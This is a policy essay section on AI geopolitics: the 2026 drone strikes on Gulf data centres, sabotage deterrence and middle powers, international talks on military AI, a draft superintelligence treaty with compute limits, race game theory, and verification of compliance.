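The war on Iran has shown that data centres are easy to damage. On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). The outages affected banks, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

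An attacker can disable a data centre without hitting its computers. Sam Winter-Levy, quoted in Kahn (2026), *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, says that knocking out some of the cooling units can take a site fully offline. These units and the backup generators usually stand in the open. A Shahed drone costs a tiny fraction of the price of a large data centre.

In September, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region remained effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had given no timetable for recovery and that the Emirates were considering underground data centres.

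The military effect is much less clear. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out what part such centres played in enemy military operations. Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, but RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether these particular buildings were used for any military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors, impose costs on American companies and disrupt daily life. There is no public evidence that the strikes slowed the American campaign, which went on to hit thousands more targets.

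Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and those who did could keep working. The episode is therefore good evidence that a cheap weapon can close a data centre, but weak evidence that it can stop a determined user of AI. Iran was already at war, so its strikes are little guide to whether a state would risk starting a war by attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia. If the strikes lead governments to bury and guard their data centres, MAIM will be harder to maintain, because it depends on each side being able to damage the other's.

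### Whether a middle power could make the threat

A middle power might manage an act of sabotage but would find it hard to use the threat of sabotage as a policy. Britain, France and South Korea rely on American intelligence, technology or protection, and would lose far more than they could gain by attacking American laboratories. India has missiles that can reach much of China, but China could retaliate with more missiles, and both have nuclear weapons. Covert cyber sabotage is less provocative, though the leading state would probably have better AI models for detecting intruders.

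Another drawback of sabotage by a third state is that it can help the target's other rivals. If India delayed the leading Chinese project by six months, the United States would benefit because its own projects would continue. To stop both countries from pulling ahead, a state would have to sabotage both repeatedly. A middle power can instead withhold a bottleneck product, which is less dangerous but also invites retaliation.

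Middle powers are more likely to be targets of sabotage than to carry it out. If a country hosts American data centres in return for access to models, America's enemies may attack them. Mueller lists hardening and concealing sites, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance as ways to make such an attack less attractive. A host country can harden the sites, but it cannot reassure China about what an American company is training there.

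### REAIM and the UN talks

Alternatively, states can agree on limits. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Thirty-five countries endorsed a non-binding declaration that states should keep humans responsible for weapons that use AI and test systems thoroughly. The United States and China did not endorse it. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a similar document in Seoul in 2024, so support has fallen even for voluntary rules.

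On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

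Rules on military AI appeal to middle powers because they cost little compared with a frontier laboratory, and because a limit that applies to everyone takes more away from the state that is ahead. They also give middle powers a say in how the leading state may use its weapons. Leading states resist because they would be giving up an advantage and some control over their own weapons in return for promises they may be unable to check.

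Some rules would restrict the leading state very little. If officers had spent five minutes checking each of the 1,000 targets that American forces struck on the first day of the war on Iran, the work would have taken about 83 hours, or roughly one eight-hour shift for ten people. A rule requiring a human to control a drone until it hits its target would be far more restrictive, because jamming can cut the link between them.

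That stricter rule would also hurt some middle powers. Ukraine relies on terminal guidance, and South Korea needs autonomous systems to make up for its shortage of soldiers. But India might gain more from a strict ban if China would otherwise field large autonomous swarms. Middle powers therefore share an interest in having rules but disagree about what the rules should require.

An agreement that leaves out the most dangerous states may not last. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines never included the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave it because they had come to fear a Russian invasion.

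### A treaty on superintelligence

Proposals for limiting the most advanced AI go much further than the UN talks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at MIRI and are mainly concerned that humans could lose control of superintelligence, but the treaty's limits would also stop either country from pulling further ahead.

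The draft treaty sets its limits by the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The upper limit is low. By the proposal's estimate, training DeepSeek's R1 model from early 2025 took about four times as many operations. Mistral trained its Large 4 on 4,000 processors for two months. If each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a cautious figure for such chips, the total was about eight times the limit. At the same speed, India's 38,000 chips working together would reach the limit in about 18 hours. The treaty would let France and India keep using the models they have but stop them from training better large ones, so it would preserve the leader's advantage but keep it from growing.

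Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that it would end the United States' lead, mean forgoing useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They want nearly every country to join, because they think that if the United States and China alone stopped, another country would catch up within a couple of years.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show when a moratorium would serve the self-interest of both leading states. In a simplified version of the model, two equal states compete for a prize worth 100. If both pause until superintelligence is safe, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 50. If one races while the other pauses, the racer has an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing is then better than a joint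 pause only if the racer's loss from a catastrophe would be less than about 233. A government should therefore prefer a joint pause if it thinks the harm from losing control of AI would far exceed the benefit of winning.

If a state expects its rival to race anyway, it will race too, because pausing alone gives up the prize without removing the danger. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two sides are nearly equal. Parity in AI capability may therefore make an arms race worse, even though it protects each side from the other's lead. Their model has only two players, so it does not show how a third state could change the outcome.

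### Checking compliance

Autonomous weapons are particularly hard to inspect. A drone that needs a pilot and one that chooses its own targets can look identical, and an operator can turn one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors would have to examine both military and commercial secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through distinct hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to large markets. A state could still cheat by running civilian software on an ordinary drone.

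Large training runs are easier to monitor because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory and placing inspectors in data centres. Clusters kept outside monitored sites could be no more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size would take about five years to reach the banned level. A hundred hidden clusters would cost about $50 million and could reach it in 18 days if they worked together efficiently. Inspectors would therefore have to look for large sites and for connections between small ones. The draft treaty also restricts some research, because better algorithms would let a cheat achieve more with the same chips.

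In the bargaining example, inspections need to keep the yearly shift in power small enough for the weaker side to prefer peace, and to give that side enough warning to respond if the leader breaks the agreement. They can do both without catching every violation.

Middle powers could be most useful at the start of the supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML knows where it has delivered its lithography machines, and South Korean firms know who buys their high-bandwidth memory. Their sales records would help inspectors estimate how many AI chips exist, so the Netherlands and South Korea have something to offer in treaty talks without threatening an embargo. Taiwan's records would be even more useful, but China would almost certainly refuse to let Taiwan sign a treaty as a state.
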